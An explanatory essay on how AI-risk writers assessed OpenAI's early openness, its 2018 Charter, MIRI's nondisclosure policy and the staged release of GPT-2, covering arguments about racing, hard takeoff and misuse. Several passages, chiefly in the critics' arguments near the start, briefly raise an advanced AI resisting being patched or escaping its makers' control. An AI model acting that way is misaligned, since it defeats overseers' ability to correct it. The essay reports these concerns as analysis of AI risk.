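# How AI-risk critics judged OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

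## What critics objected to before 2018

OpenAI, the American AI company best known for ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory that promised to share its research widely. In April 2018 it adopted a Charter, a short statement of principles in which it said it expected to publish less, and in February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text. By then several AI-risk critics had been warning for years that the laboratory's openness was dangerous. Openness here means publishing research, code, data and trained models for anyone to use. The critics were a loose group of writers and researchers who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who faulted OpenAI for making one more likely. They had three separate complaints, and a laboratory could address one without addressing the others.

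In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it had no need to earn money for shareholders and had $1 billion in commitments from backers including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

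Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk thought it better to have many AIs than a small number. Altman argued that this would be safer because most people are good, so many AIs would hold the occasional bad actor in check, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

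OpenAI's launch announcement at first contained a safety qualification that soon disappeared. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on launch day with the hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible", and Alexander quoted it that way six days after the launch. In private, the founders left themselves more room to withhold work. According to the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing which work to open-source. That November, he planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The emails became public years later, through a lawsuit between the two men and OpenAI's own posts in 2024, so early critics could judge only the public promise.

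### Careless hands

Alexander opened with a parable about a group of rich and clever people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from the engine of a Model T Ford, but it destroys a hemisphere unless the builder gets it exactly right. They send the instructions to every household in the world, and the world ends about a week later.

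Levy had asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a Dr. Evil. Alexander thought this was the wrong worry, because he hardly dared expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to obey anyone at all. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral would win if they started even. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give the team enough of a lead to finish testing. But if Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral will download it and switch the AI on without waiting for the tests, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

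This argument needs two premises. The first is that AI is hard to control. Alexander pointed out that Google Maps still occasionally sends a driver over a cliff after years of refinement. Google can patch Maps, but a system more capable than its makers might resist being patched. The second is what he called a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in ability. His example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has started building a ring around the sun. He argued mostly from evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons, so perhaps researchers need a few basic principles and after that mainly more hardware. If the jump is fast, Dr. Good has to do the testing on the cow-level system, before the jump, and publication takes away the time to do it.

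Alexander stated the second premise more firmly in one copy of his essay than in another. In the copy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, he wrote outright that he expected AI to pass from below human level to far above it very quickly. At the same point in *Should AI Be Open?* on his own blog, he instead asked what follows if progress is not slow and control is not easy. Either way, he accepted that if AI "saunters lazily" past human level, many roughly equal systems will exist, people will have time to adjust them, and the main issue will be who controls them. He granted that OpenAI's model makes the most sense in that world.

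Alexander still thought the gain there was small. He argued that Microsoft never turned Windows into control of the internet, that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that a government would break up any company that grew too strong. This is the hastiest part of the essay, and it depends heavily on regulators noticing in time. Malicious users, such as his Dr. Evil, become a concern again only if AI advances quickly and still obeys its owner. In that case, Alexander advised against giving them the research.

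The obvious reply to this objection is that OpenAI could share its work while the systems were still weak and stop before the jump. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave roughly that reply to his co-founders after reading the essay in January 2016. But a hard takeoff, if it happens, may give very little warning of when to stop. Alexander seems to have half expected the reply. Near the end of the essay, he guessed that OpenAI was an act of desperation by careful people in a race that was already heating up. He came closest to a concrete request when he hoped that its leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

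### The leader's margin

A careful developer can also run out of time, a problem the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put at the centre of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He began, though, by praising openness, which he defined as releasing all relevant code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't leave less of it for others, so free release spreads the benefits at little cost. Over the medium term the effects are less clear, because firms that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in developing them. But a single laboratory that published more than its rivals would probably do some good, and in the near term Bostrom found almost any increase in openness desirable.

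His long-term analysis reached a different conclusion. He asked how openness affects two problems: getting an extremely advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good. He thought openness would speed up AI only modestly but would have a larger effect on how close the race was. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them reach the front together. This increases the pressure on rival developers to cut safety work to avoid falling behind, which people in the field call race dynamics.

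Bostrom argued that publication could take away a leading developer's option to pause for safety work. Some of that work may depend on the details of the particular system, so nobody can do it until the rest of the system exists. He imagined six months of such work. If it takes eight months instead, a leader who is twelve months ahead finishes with four months to spare. But if publication cuts the lead to three months, the nearest rival reaches the same capability five months before the leader has finished. The leader can then switch the system on with five months of safety work undone, or keep working and hope the rival doesn't switch its own system on first.

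Hoping is fine if the rival is equally careful, because the rival then needs eight months of its own and finishes in month eleven, three months behind the leader. The danger comes entirely from a rival that skips the work, and the leader may have no way of knowing which kind it faces. Publication also adds rivals, and Bostrom expected a large enough pool to contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If, for illustration, each rival independently has a one-in-ten chance of being such a team, the risk is 10 per cent with one rival and about 65 per cent with ten.

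He added a variant in which safety reduces performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead can run the safe one without being overtaken.

This argument assumes that being first matters a lot and that some of the safety work can only be done at the end. If researchers could do most of the eight months' work in advance, on weaker systems, a three-month lead might be enough. The argument doesn't depend on Alexander's scenario, in which AI goes from the level of a cow to superintelligence within a month.

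Bostrom also took up Musk's claim that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". He agreed that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, but doubted that it helps keep AI under control. Competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species, and AIs built from one open design might all share the same flaw. Openness could even help create a monopoly. If the last missing piece turns out to be a single clever idea, a small group could add it to everyone else's published work and take control of the future.

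Bostrom also saw real benefits in openness. Outsiders who can inspect a system may catch what its builders miss, and builders probably fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, since they get less feedback on it. A lasting commitment to share would give everyone less reason to hurry, because the losers of the race would still enjoy the results. Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, but he counted the loss of the option to pause as an important negative. In the abstract, he singled out openness about safety measures and goals as plausibly good on every count. In the worked example, a leader who published only safety methods could keep the twelve-month lead and might shorten the eight months for everybody.

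### One more laboratory

In 2015, DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owned, was widely thought to lead AI development. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) started from this premise in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that a comfortable lead would have let DeepMind stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but now it had a credible competitor. Each team would worry that the other was about to release something unsafe and would trust itself more than the other, so each would have a reason to rush out a system that it thought was probably all right. Hoffman added that OpenAI's publications would help still more competitors, some of them less careful, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because OpenAI would be DeepMind's rival even if it published nothing.

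The founders' emails, which Hoffman could not have seen, fit his account fairly well. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that on launch day Altman had heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and that he proposed raising salaries immediately. Two months later Musk described DeepMind as a source of "extreme mental stress". The emails show competition for staff and position, but not whether it led anyone to do less safety work.

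Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. Some practitioners had a similar impression. One person who commented on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-risk critics, had worked at a machine-learning start-up where people debated superintelligence over lunch but considered their own models nowhere near improving themselves. If the laboratories' work was indeed irrelevant, Hoffman's complaint was instead that OpenAI diverted money and attention from work on AI risk. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker with an interest in AI risk, had just given OpenAI what he described as its largest grant ever in order to put its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board. By his account, the grant exceeded the project's recent grants to four organisations focused on AI risk combined,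 and Karnofsky's attention went to OpenAI as well.

Hoffman's readers strongly disputed his account of a race. One pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups older than OpenAI, so the race was not between only two parties. Another thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had done vastly more than OpenAI to spur on Asian governments and companies. A third thought it helped to have people warn about safety from inside a laboratory that did excellent research, because others would listen to them. These replies greatly weaken the idea that OpenAI started a race, but do less to weaken the idea that it added to one. Nobody in the exchange, including Hoffman, had a way to measure how much it added.

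The same comments show an early form of the suspicion that later met OpenAI's announcements. One reader reported hearing from everyone close to the matter that the "Open" was in name only. Another noted that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had both said they would not release dangerous work. Hoffman was not persuaded. In April 2017, a year before the Charter, he wrote that this looked to him like strategic ambiguity. He suggested that people might do best to treat OpenAI as an attempt to be known as the good guys of AI and to distrust its specific promises. Publishing less could not have answered his argument about racing. OpenAI would have had to stop competing, which it offered to do in the Charter under certain conditions.

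### The opposite complaint

Openness advocates, the researchers and campaigners who faulted OpenAI for sharing too little, would attack the same decisions for the opposite reason. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, was an early statement of their case. It argued that a fast takeoff is unlikely, because an AI needs knowledge as well as computing power and has to gain that knowledge by interacting with the world. The first human-level systems would therefore be hard to hide. Dr. Amoral might well download the code, but governments, under pressure from a public that wanted transparency, could find his project and stop it.

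So the two groups disagreed about facts (how fast AI would improve and how easily anyone could detect a secret project) at least as much as about values. The AI safety community was also divided, according to a post the Future of Life Institute hosted after Bostrom's paper came out. Many feared leaving AGI, meaning AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, in the hands of one company, and many others feared letting anyone download it. The post's author thought complete secrecy and complete openness both looked really bad and wanted a compromise, which seemed possible because a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others.

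## The 2018 Charter and its first readers

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018. It states the laboratory's mission and has four short sections, titled broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. In the preamble, OpenAI described the Charter as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the laboratory, but did not name the outsiders.

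By then, some people who worried about AI risk had moved closer to OpenAI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018) puts the Open Philanthropy grant that Hoffman had complained about at $30 million. It also lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of work on AI risk, among the new donors that OpenAI announced in February 2018. OpenAI also announced then that Musk, its co-chair, was leaving the board but would remain a donor and adviser. Musk had wanted to put AI in as many hands as possible. Seven weeks after he left the board, OpenAI published a strategy that no longer promised this, though the timing may be a coincidence.

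OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI, which by its definition must be highly autonomous, benefits all of humanity. It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build it. This is relevant to the complaint about racing, because a laboratory has less reason to hurry if it can succeed without building AGI first.

### From access to benefit

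In 2015 Altman had told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. In the Charter, OpenAI instead promised to use any influence it had over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI could keep this promise without giving anyone else a copy of the AGI.

This is a large concession to Alexander's argument, whatever OpenAI's reasons. His Dr. Amoral wins by downloading Dr. Good's design, which he can't do if Dr. Good keeps it private. The concession also removes the prospect that had most alarmed readers in 2015, that a laboratory would give a superintelligence to anyone who asked.

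But OpenAI had promised access because Musk and Altman wanted there to be many AIs, fearing what the owner of a single one might do. The Charter still reflected that fear, but it replaced the promise of access with one developer's promise to behave well. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the term for what a trustee owes to the people whose money he manages. It promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders as it gathered the substantial resources it expected to need. Beneficiaries can sue a trustee, but humanity has no obvious way to sue OpenAI. The word "unduly" also leaves OpenAI to judge how much concentration of power is too much.

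A developer that shares less keeps a longer lead, which Bostrom had linked both to more careful work and to a greater risk of monopoly. People who mainly fear losing control of AI can accept that tradeoff more easily than those who mainly fear what its owners might do with it.

### Standing aside and keeping up

Under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. It also warned of a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions", a danger that Bostrom's readers would have recognised. To avoid this, OpenAI pledged that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

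The pledge is the only part of the Charter that directly addresses Hoffman's complaint about OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind. Bostrom's example gives a rough idea of how much it could help. Suppose again that the leader needs eight months for its final safety work, and that OpenAI is three months behind and a third laboratory five. If OpenAI stops, the leader's margin grows from three months to five, which is still too short. But if OpenAI's researchers then help finish the remaining work in under five months, the leader can finish before anyone catches up. So the promise to assist may matter as much as the promise to stop. Neither promise would help much if the third laboratory were only one month behind.

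The pledge applies only if OpenAI is behind and approves of whoever is ahead. This condition is awkward because Hoffman argued that each laboratory would trust itself more than the other. OpenAI would have to decide whether its rival was value-aligned when it had the most to lose by saying yes. If it decided that the rival was reckless, it could keep competing without breaking the pledge, and the two would be in the race Hoffman described. If OpenAI was ahead, the pledge would have no effect, since it bound nobody else.

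The pledge could still have slowed the race early on. If DeepMind's leaders expected OpenAI to step aside for them eventually, they had less reason to rush in 2018. I think this is the best case for the pledge as a response to Hoffman, but it depends entirely on whether DeepMind believed the pledge. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements that it would work out later.

In the Charter's section on technical leadership, OpenAI then restated what Hoffman had objected to. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also expected AI to have broad effects before AGI, and would try to lead in the areas that fit its mission and expertise. But a laboratory at the cutting edge competes closely with the others there, whatever its intentions,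 so the better OpenAI did at technical leadership, the closer it would make the race it had just said it feared.

OpenAI's reasoning resembles a defence that one of Hoffman's readers offered in 2017, that people listen to safety warnings from somebody who does excellent research. The pledge strengthens that defence somewhat, because a promise to stop competing means little from a laboratory that nobody regards as a competitor, and a weak laboratory would not help the leader much either. But the same reasoning would have every well-meaning laboratory try to reach the front, where each would reduce the existing leader's advantage. OpenAI set no limit on how hard it would compete before the pledge applied.

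### Publishing less

The last part of the Charter, on cooperation, covered how openly OpenAI would share its work. OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods that would help society on the way to AGI. At the time this included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

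That division is very close to Bostrom's earlier one between safety measures and everything else. A laboratory that holds back its most capable methods gives Dr. Amoral less to download and keeps more of its lead. On both points, the Charter gave the critics of openness most of what they could have asked for in principle.

In practice it gave them less. In the Charter, OpenAI "commits" to using its influence for everyone's benefit and to standing aside for a safer rival, but it only "expects" to publish less. It set no date for this, and it didn't say how it would decide which results were too dangerous to share, or who would decide. Alexander had hoped that OpenAI's leaders had a process for this, but the Charter contains none. If AI improves as suddenly as he feared, OpenAI might start publishing less too late. OpenAI first acted on this expectation ten months later, when it withheld the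 full GPT-2.

Nine days after the Charter appeared, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, explained these concerns more fully to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, which enclosed the text of the Charter, Clark (2018) argued that much of AI is dual-use, meaning that the same technology can serve good and bad ends. For example, a technique that finds tumours in X-rays can also train a system for surveillance. Governments usually control dangerous technology by restricting access to it, but software spreads easily, runs on ordinary computers and has developers all over the world. So Clark thought developers themselves had to change their habits, by thinking twice before releasing anything that others could trivially turn to harm and by looking at their own work as an attacker would.

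Nearly all his examples were of people misusing AI that works. He described DeepFakes, a technique from the previous year that people had used to put celebrities' faces on actors in pornographic films, and asked what would happen if someone did the same to a politician. He also cited a report that OpenAI had helped to write. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considered how someone might use cleaning robots to deliver bombs. Alexander had thought that this kind of misuse, by a Dr. Evil, was the wrong thing to worry about.

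Clark also mentioned accidents, telling Congress that AI systems make mistakes that seem alien to their developers and that OpenAI wanted developers everywhere to use safety techniques. But this was a reason to share more, and he gave no example of a result that OpenAI should withhold because a careless team might lose control of it. A reader of Alexander's essay could therefore welcome the forecast of less publishing and still doubt that OpenAI had accepted his argument for it. In Clark's defense, Congress was probably a poor place to discuss superintelligence, and deepfakes already existed.

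The testimony also shows that OpenAI was ambivalent about competition. Clark said that much of OpenAI's research was about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities, and he advised Congress to make sure that the United States continued to define the frontier. But he wanted less secrecy in some areas, and complained that companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures to themselves. He also said that everyone should work to make it easier and more acceptable for private companies to commit publicly to standards, and gave the Charter as an example. Pledges from other laboratories would have covered some of the cases that OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge left out.

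### A handful of comments

The Charter contained much of what AI-risk critics had asked for, but they wrote very little about it. The LessWrong user wunan posted a link to it on the day it came out. Timelines Wiki also records discussions on Reddit's machine-learning forum and Hacker News, and one news story, by Tristan Greene in The Next Web. According to its headline, the company Musk had co-founded intended to create machines with real intelligence. The Next Web apparently considered OpenAI's ambition to build AGI more newsworthy than its offer to let someone else build it.

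Under wunan's link, one reader called the Charter "pretty encouraging". To this reader, OpenAI's goals had seemed either dubious or confusing a few years earlier, but its principles now at least seemed reasonable. The reader could not remember whether OpenAI had really wanted to give everyone an AGI or that was a caricature, and had not followed OpenAI closely enough to know whether it could stick to its principles.

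Another commenter traced the idea of giving everyone an AGI to Musk and Altman's interview with Levy, but argued that it had never really been the staff's position. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, had said within a couple of weeks of the launch that the laboratory was not obliged to share everything and that in this sense its name was a misnomer. He compared a breakthrough towards superintelligence to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, which had led scientists to hold a conference on how to proceed. In January 2016 Brockman had called the mission the one goal that could not change and everything else, including openness, a tactic. He gave a commercial reason for an exception to openness, not a danger, saying that an important collaboration might require OpenAI to write proprietary code for a company. But he also said that OpenAI would put safety before openness if they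 conflicted.

This comment bears on whether the Charter was a concession. If OpenAI's staff had always regarded openness as conditional, the laboratory did not change its mind in April 2018, and critics could hardly claim to have persuaded it. The founders' emails, still private at the time, support the commenter, since they show that Altman was planning a safety check on releases before OpenAI launched. But Musk and Altman were OpenAI's co-chairs, and what they told Levy was not a caricature of its position. I think the Charter moved OpenAI's official promise closer to what some of its people had been saying for two years. This was still a change, because outsiders can hold a laboratory to its official promise much more easily than to a researcher's remark in an interview.

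The pledge to stop competing drew the warmest reactions. A weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, listed the Charter among that week's highlights. Its writer was "very excited" by the Charter, took it as a good sign that the important developers could cooperate and avoid a competitive race, and singled out the pledge. The digest did not mention the forecast about publishing.

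The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that had worked on the risk from superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone, chose the other passage, the Charter's prediction about publishing. MIRI's *May 2018 Newsletter* (2018), dated 31 May, put the prediction first in its list of outside news and links. This suggests that MIRI's staff found it important, and six months later they made a similar decision about publishing their own research.

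In June a reader raised the Charter again in one of LessWrong's open threads, which are for topics that don't need their own post. The reader quoted the pledge and the forecast about publishing, and called the Charter incredibly good and pretty important news. To the reader it seemed genuine and "distinct from trying to merely appease critics". But the reader had seen nobody on LessWrong mention it and wondered whether the enthusiasm was naive. Wunan's link had been on the site for about two months by then, so it can't have drawn much attention.

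The last known verdict of the year came from a long review of AI safety organisations, written to help donors decide where to give. The reviewer did not favour openness and gave no credit to programmes for "democratising" AI. The reviewer thought the Charter contained what one would want it to, and called the stop-and-assist pledge very sensible. The reviewer also noted that OpenAI, like MIRI, expected to publish less.

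The record from 2018 consists of comments from about five people and one newsletter item. Everyone who gave an opinion was favourable, though two had doubts, one about OpenAI's ability to keep its word and the other about their own judgement. None of them discussed the commitment to stay on the cutting edge, although it was the part of the Charter that conflicted most plainly with the argument Hoffman had made only a year earlier. Nobody worked through how the pledge would apply to a rival that OpenAI distrusted.

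The best-known critics, Alexander, Hoffman and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, seem to have published nothing about the Charter in 2018, though any of them may have made a remark that is now hard to find. Their silence is difficult to interpret. They may have approved, given their views to OpenAI in private, or thought that a statement of principles meant little until OpenAI acted on it. Hoffman's advice in 2017 to distrust OpenAI's specific promises fits the last explanation, but he gave it before the Charter existed. It would be wrong to say either that the Charter won these three over or that AI-risk critics rejected it as rhetoric.

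### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

MIRI responded to the dangers of openness by restricting publication much more than OpenAI did. On 22 November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) defined the term to mean that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. OpenAI still published most of its research, though it expected to withhold more in future.

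MIRI worked on safety. Bostrom had recommended openness about safety measures, and OpenAI had written in the Charter that sharing safety research would become more important. Both assumed that people can tell safety research apart from research that makes AI more capable. Soares doubted that this was always possible for MIRI's work, which he called deconfusion. By this he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

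Soares explained the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error can be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but not faster, so anyone who discovers something similar about AI should make it public. Probability theory alone can't sort photographs of cats, but researchers relied on it heavily to develop the neural networks that can. An insight into AI safety that resembles probability theory might help others build more powerful AI years later, and its discoverer might not foresee this. Soares concluded that MIRI should release results cautiously and sometimes after very long delays.

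He also thought that fear of spillover was making his researchers worse at their work. Many of them, he wrote, flinched away from an idea if they hadn't yet spent much time considering whether it could also make AI more capable. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, researchers reported that they could think more freely. This evidence is weak, since it is only MIRI's own staff describing how they felt. But it suggests that researchers who don't have to publish can have an idea first and worry about its safety afterwards, a benefit of secrecy that neither Bostrom nor Alexander had discussed.

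Other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. Soares compared its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his many discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages that few people could use. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations, and other AI researchers would likewise lose little by waiting until MIRI understood its own results better. Soares admitted that most outsiders would probably consider the work of academic interest only, which suggests that publishing it would not have been very dangerous in the short run. He also thought that spillover mattered less if existing methods were already close to producing AGI.

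Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and judge new researchers, get useful criticism from outside and show donors that it deserved their money. He said these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but that it could accept them now that it had more money and cared less about outreach. Some of the drawbacks were slow to appear. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed the policy and reported that recruiting was going increasingly well. By 2024 MIRI had changed course for other reasons. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time and had made public communication and policy its top priority.

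Soares was not eager to push MIRI's ideas on anyone until they were much clearer, but he would make an exception for a project with a commitment to the common good, a serious attitude to security and a strong interest in deconfusion. This exception resembles OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge, because MIRI also proposed to help a developer it trusted and to decide for itself whom to trust. But MIRI was not building AGI, so it would have given up much less by helping.

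LessWrong readers commented more on MIRI's announcement than on the Charter, though still not much. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement there, and eight people left twelve comments. MIRI was close to the site's users, and its policy changed what they could read, whereas OpenAI had said only that it might publish less in the future.

The reviewer writing for donors, who had found the Charter so sensible, was much less comfortable with MIRI's secrecy. By the reviewer's account, MIRI had published essentially nothing in 2018. Donors could not tell whether its researchers were protecting the world from dangerous ideas, had failed to produce anything, or simply enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. Funding people who ask for trust invites charlatans, but refusing to fund them rewards researchers for revealing things they ought to keep quiet.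 The reviewer suggested that a few large donors might read the secret work and vouch for it, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

The reviewer did not raise this problem in the entry on OpenAI's Charter, though it applies there at least as strongly. Soares himself said that in 2018 MIRI's unpublished ideas were of little use to anyone else, but a laboratory at the cutting edge of capabilities would sometimes withhold results that its competitors badly wanted. Outsiders would then have to guess whether it was protecting the public or its own lead, because OpenAI gave them no way to check.

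Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) connected MIRI's announcement to the Charter's forecast. It described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings and called this the most extreme reaction to the problem so far. Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios it was useful that an AI research organisation had taken the step, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. He said that the question of when to keep research private was worth debating, and that OpenAI was still in the early stages of doing what it had forecast in the Charter.

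## How GPT-2 was released

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, ten months after the Charter, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible next word is in a piece of text. OpenAI made it mainly by scaling up an earlier model, GPT, using more than ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and more than ten times as much training text.

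*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built GPT-2. The researchers gathered web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only those whose links had earned at least three points from other users. They took this as a rough sign that somebody had found the page interesting, useful or just funny. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Training adjusted the full model's roughly 1.5 billion parameters to make it better at predicting the next word on those pages.

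The mathematics behind this is simple. The probability of a text is the probability of its first word, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A model that has learned these probabilities can also generate text. It picks the next word at random, favoring more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats. For many of their samples, Radford and colleagues limited each choice to the forty most likely words.

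Web pages contain incidental examples of many other tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, so a model that predicts text well picks up some ability at those tasks too. Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:", internet slang that introduces a summary. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 also answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford tried 100 of the same questions and got 14 right.

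The samples were more impressive than the scores. Given an opening about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 generated a news story that quoted a biologist called Jorge Pérez and gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI hand-picked the samples in its announcement and reported that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

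Radford and colleagues also printed unselected samples from their smallest and largest models side by side. Given a prompt from an article on Spanish history, the smallest model continued with an emperor of Naples and a King Alfred II of Sweden. The largest kept to the Reconquista, the Christian conquest of Muslim Spain, and correctly dated its end to 1492, but it also had a Ferdinand IX win the Battle of Poitiers in 1189. It was much better at sounding like an encyclopedia than at getting facts right, but sounding like one is enough for someone who wants to write fake news.

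### What OpenAI published and what it kept

In February OpenAI published the paper, code for generating text, and the weights of the smallest of four models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. OpenAI withheld the training code, the dataset and the weights of the three larger models. It also released samples of the largest model's output, which are linked from a mirror of its early code page on DAGsHub. Outsiders could therefore read what the model wrote but not prompt it themselves.

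OpenAI described its method in the GPT-2 paper, which gave the number of layers in each model, explained how to collect the web pages, and reported that performance rose steadily with size. The largest model had not yet learned all it could from its data, so more training would probably have improved it. Outsiders filled some of the gaps. In *gpt-2*, the developer raylin01 credited another programmer, nshepperd, with adding a training script to OpenAI's code. A rival laboratory could learn much of what it needed from the paper, so withholding the weights mattered most to people who lacked the skill or the computers to train such a model themselves.

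OpenAI released the larger models over the following nine months. It had initially miscounted the parameters, so early accounts give slightly smaller sizes than later ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, uses the corrected figures.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters as first announced | Corrected figure | What came with it |
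|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | The first version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | The updated report, a stronger detector |

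The date of the last release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

GPT-2's release became known as a staged release, which means publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, with study in between. OpenAI did not use the term in February, when it said that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. On its early code page, it said it was "still considering" releasing the larger models. OpenAI first described a plan to release the models gradually in a May update to the announcement. People who reacted in February were therefore judging a decision to withhold GPT-2, with no promise that the full model would follow.

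### The reasons OpenAI gave

In February OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine for such models. People might generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of these things by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that language models would make them cheaper and so allow more of them.

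OpenAI then quoted the Charter's forecast that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It described the GPT-2 decision as "potentially representing the early beginnings" of such concerns, which it expected might grow. It also admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI also called the decision, and its public discussion of it, an experiment. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated how to publish work that others could misuse. OpenAI thought AI researchers would eventually also need shared norms about what to publish, when and to whom, and it hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study. This reason could apply even if GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. Some researchers suspected that OpenAI also wanted publicity.

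OpenAI argued that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations could at first reproduce and publish its results, and would give people more time to discuss the consequences. It did not claim that it could keep such models out of circulation, because it knew that some researchers could reproduce the results and publish them.

All four dangers come from people misusing a system that does what they ask. OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-2 might escape human control. Its decision therefore answered only part of Alexander's objection to openness. OpenAI had accepted that a laboratory cannot choose who downloads its work, but it was trying to keep GPT-2 from Dr. Evil, whereas Alexander had worried mainly about the careless Dr. Amoral.

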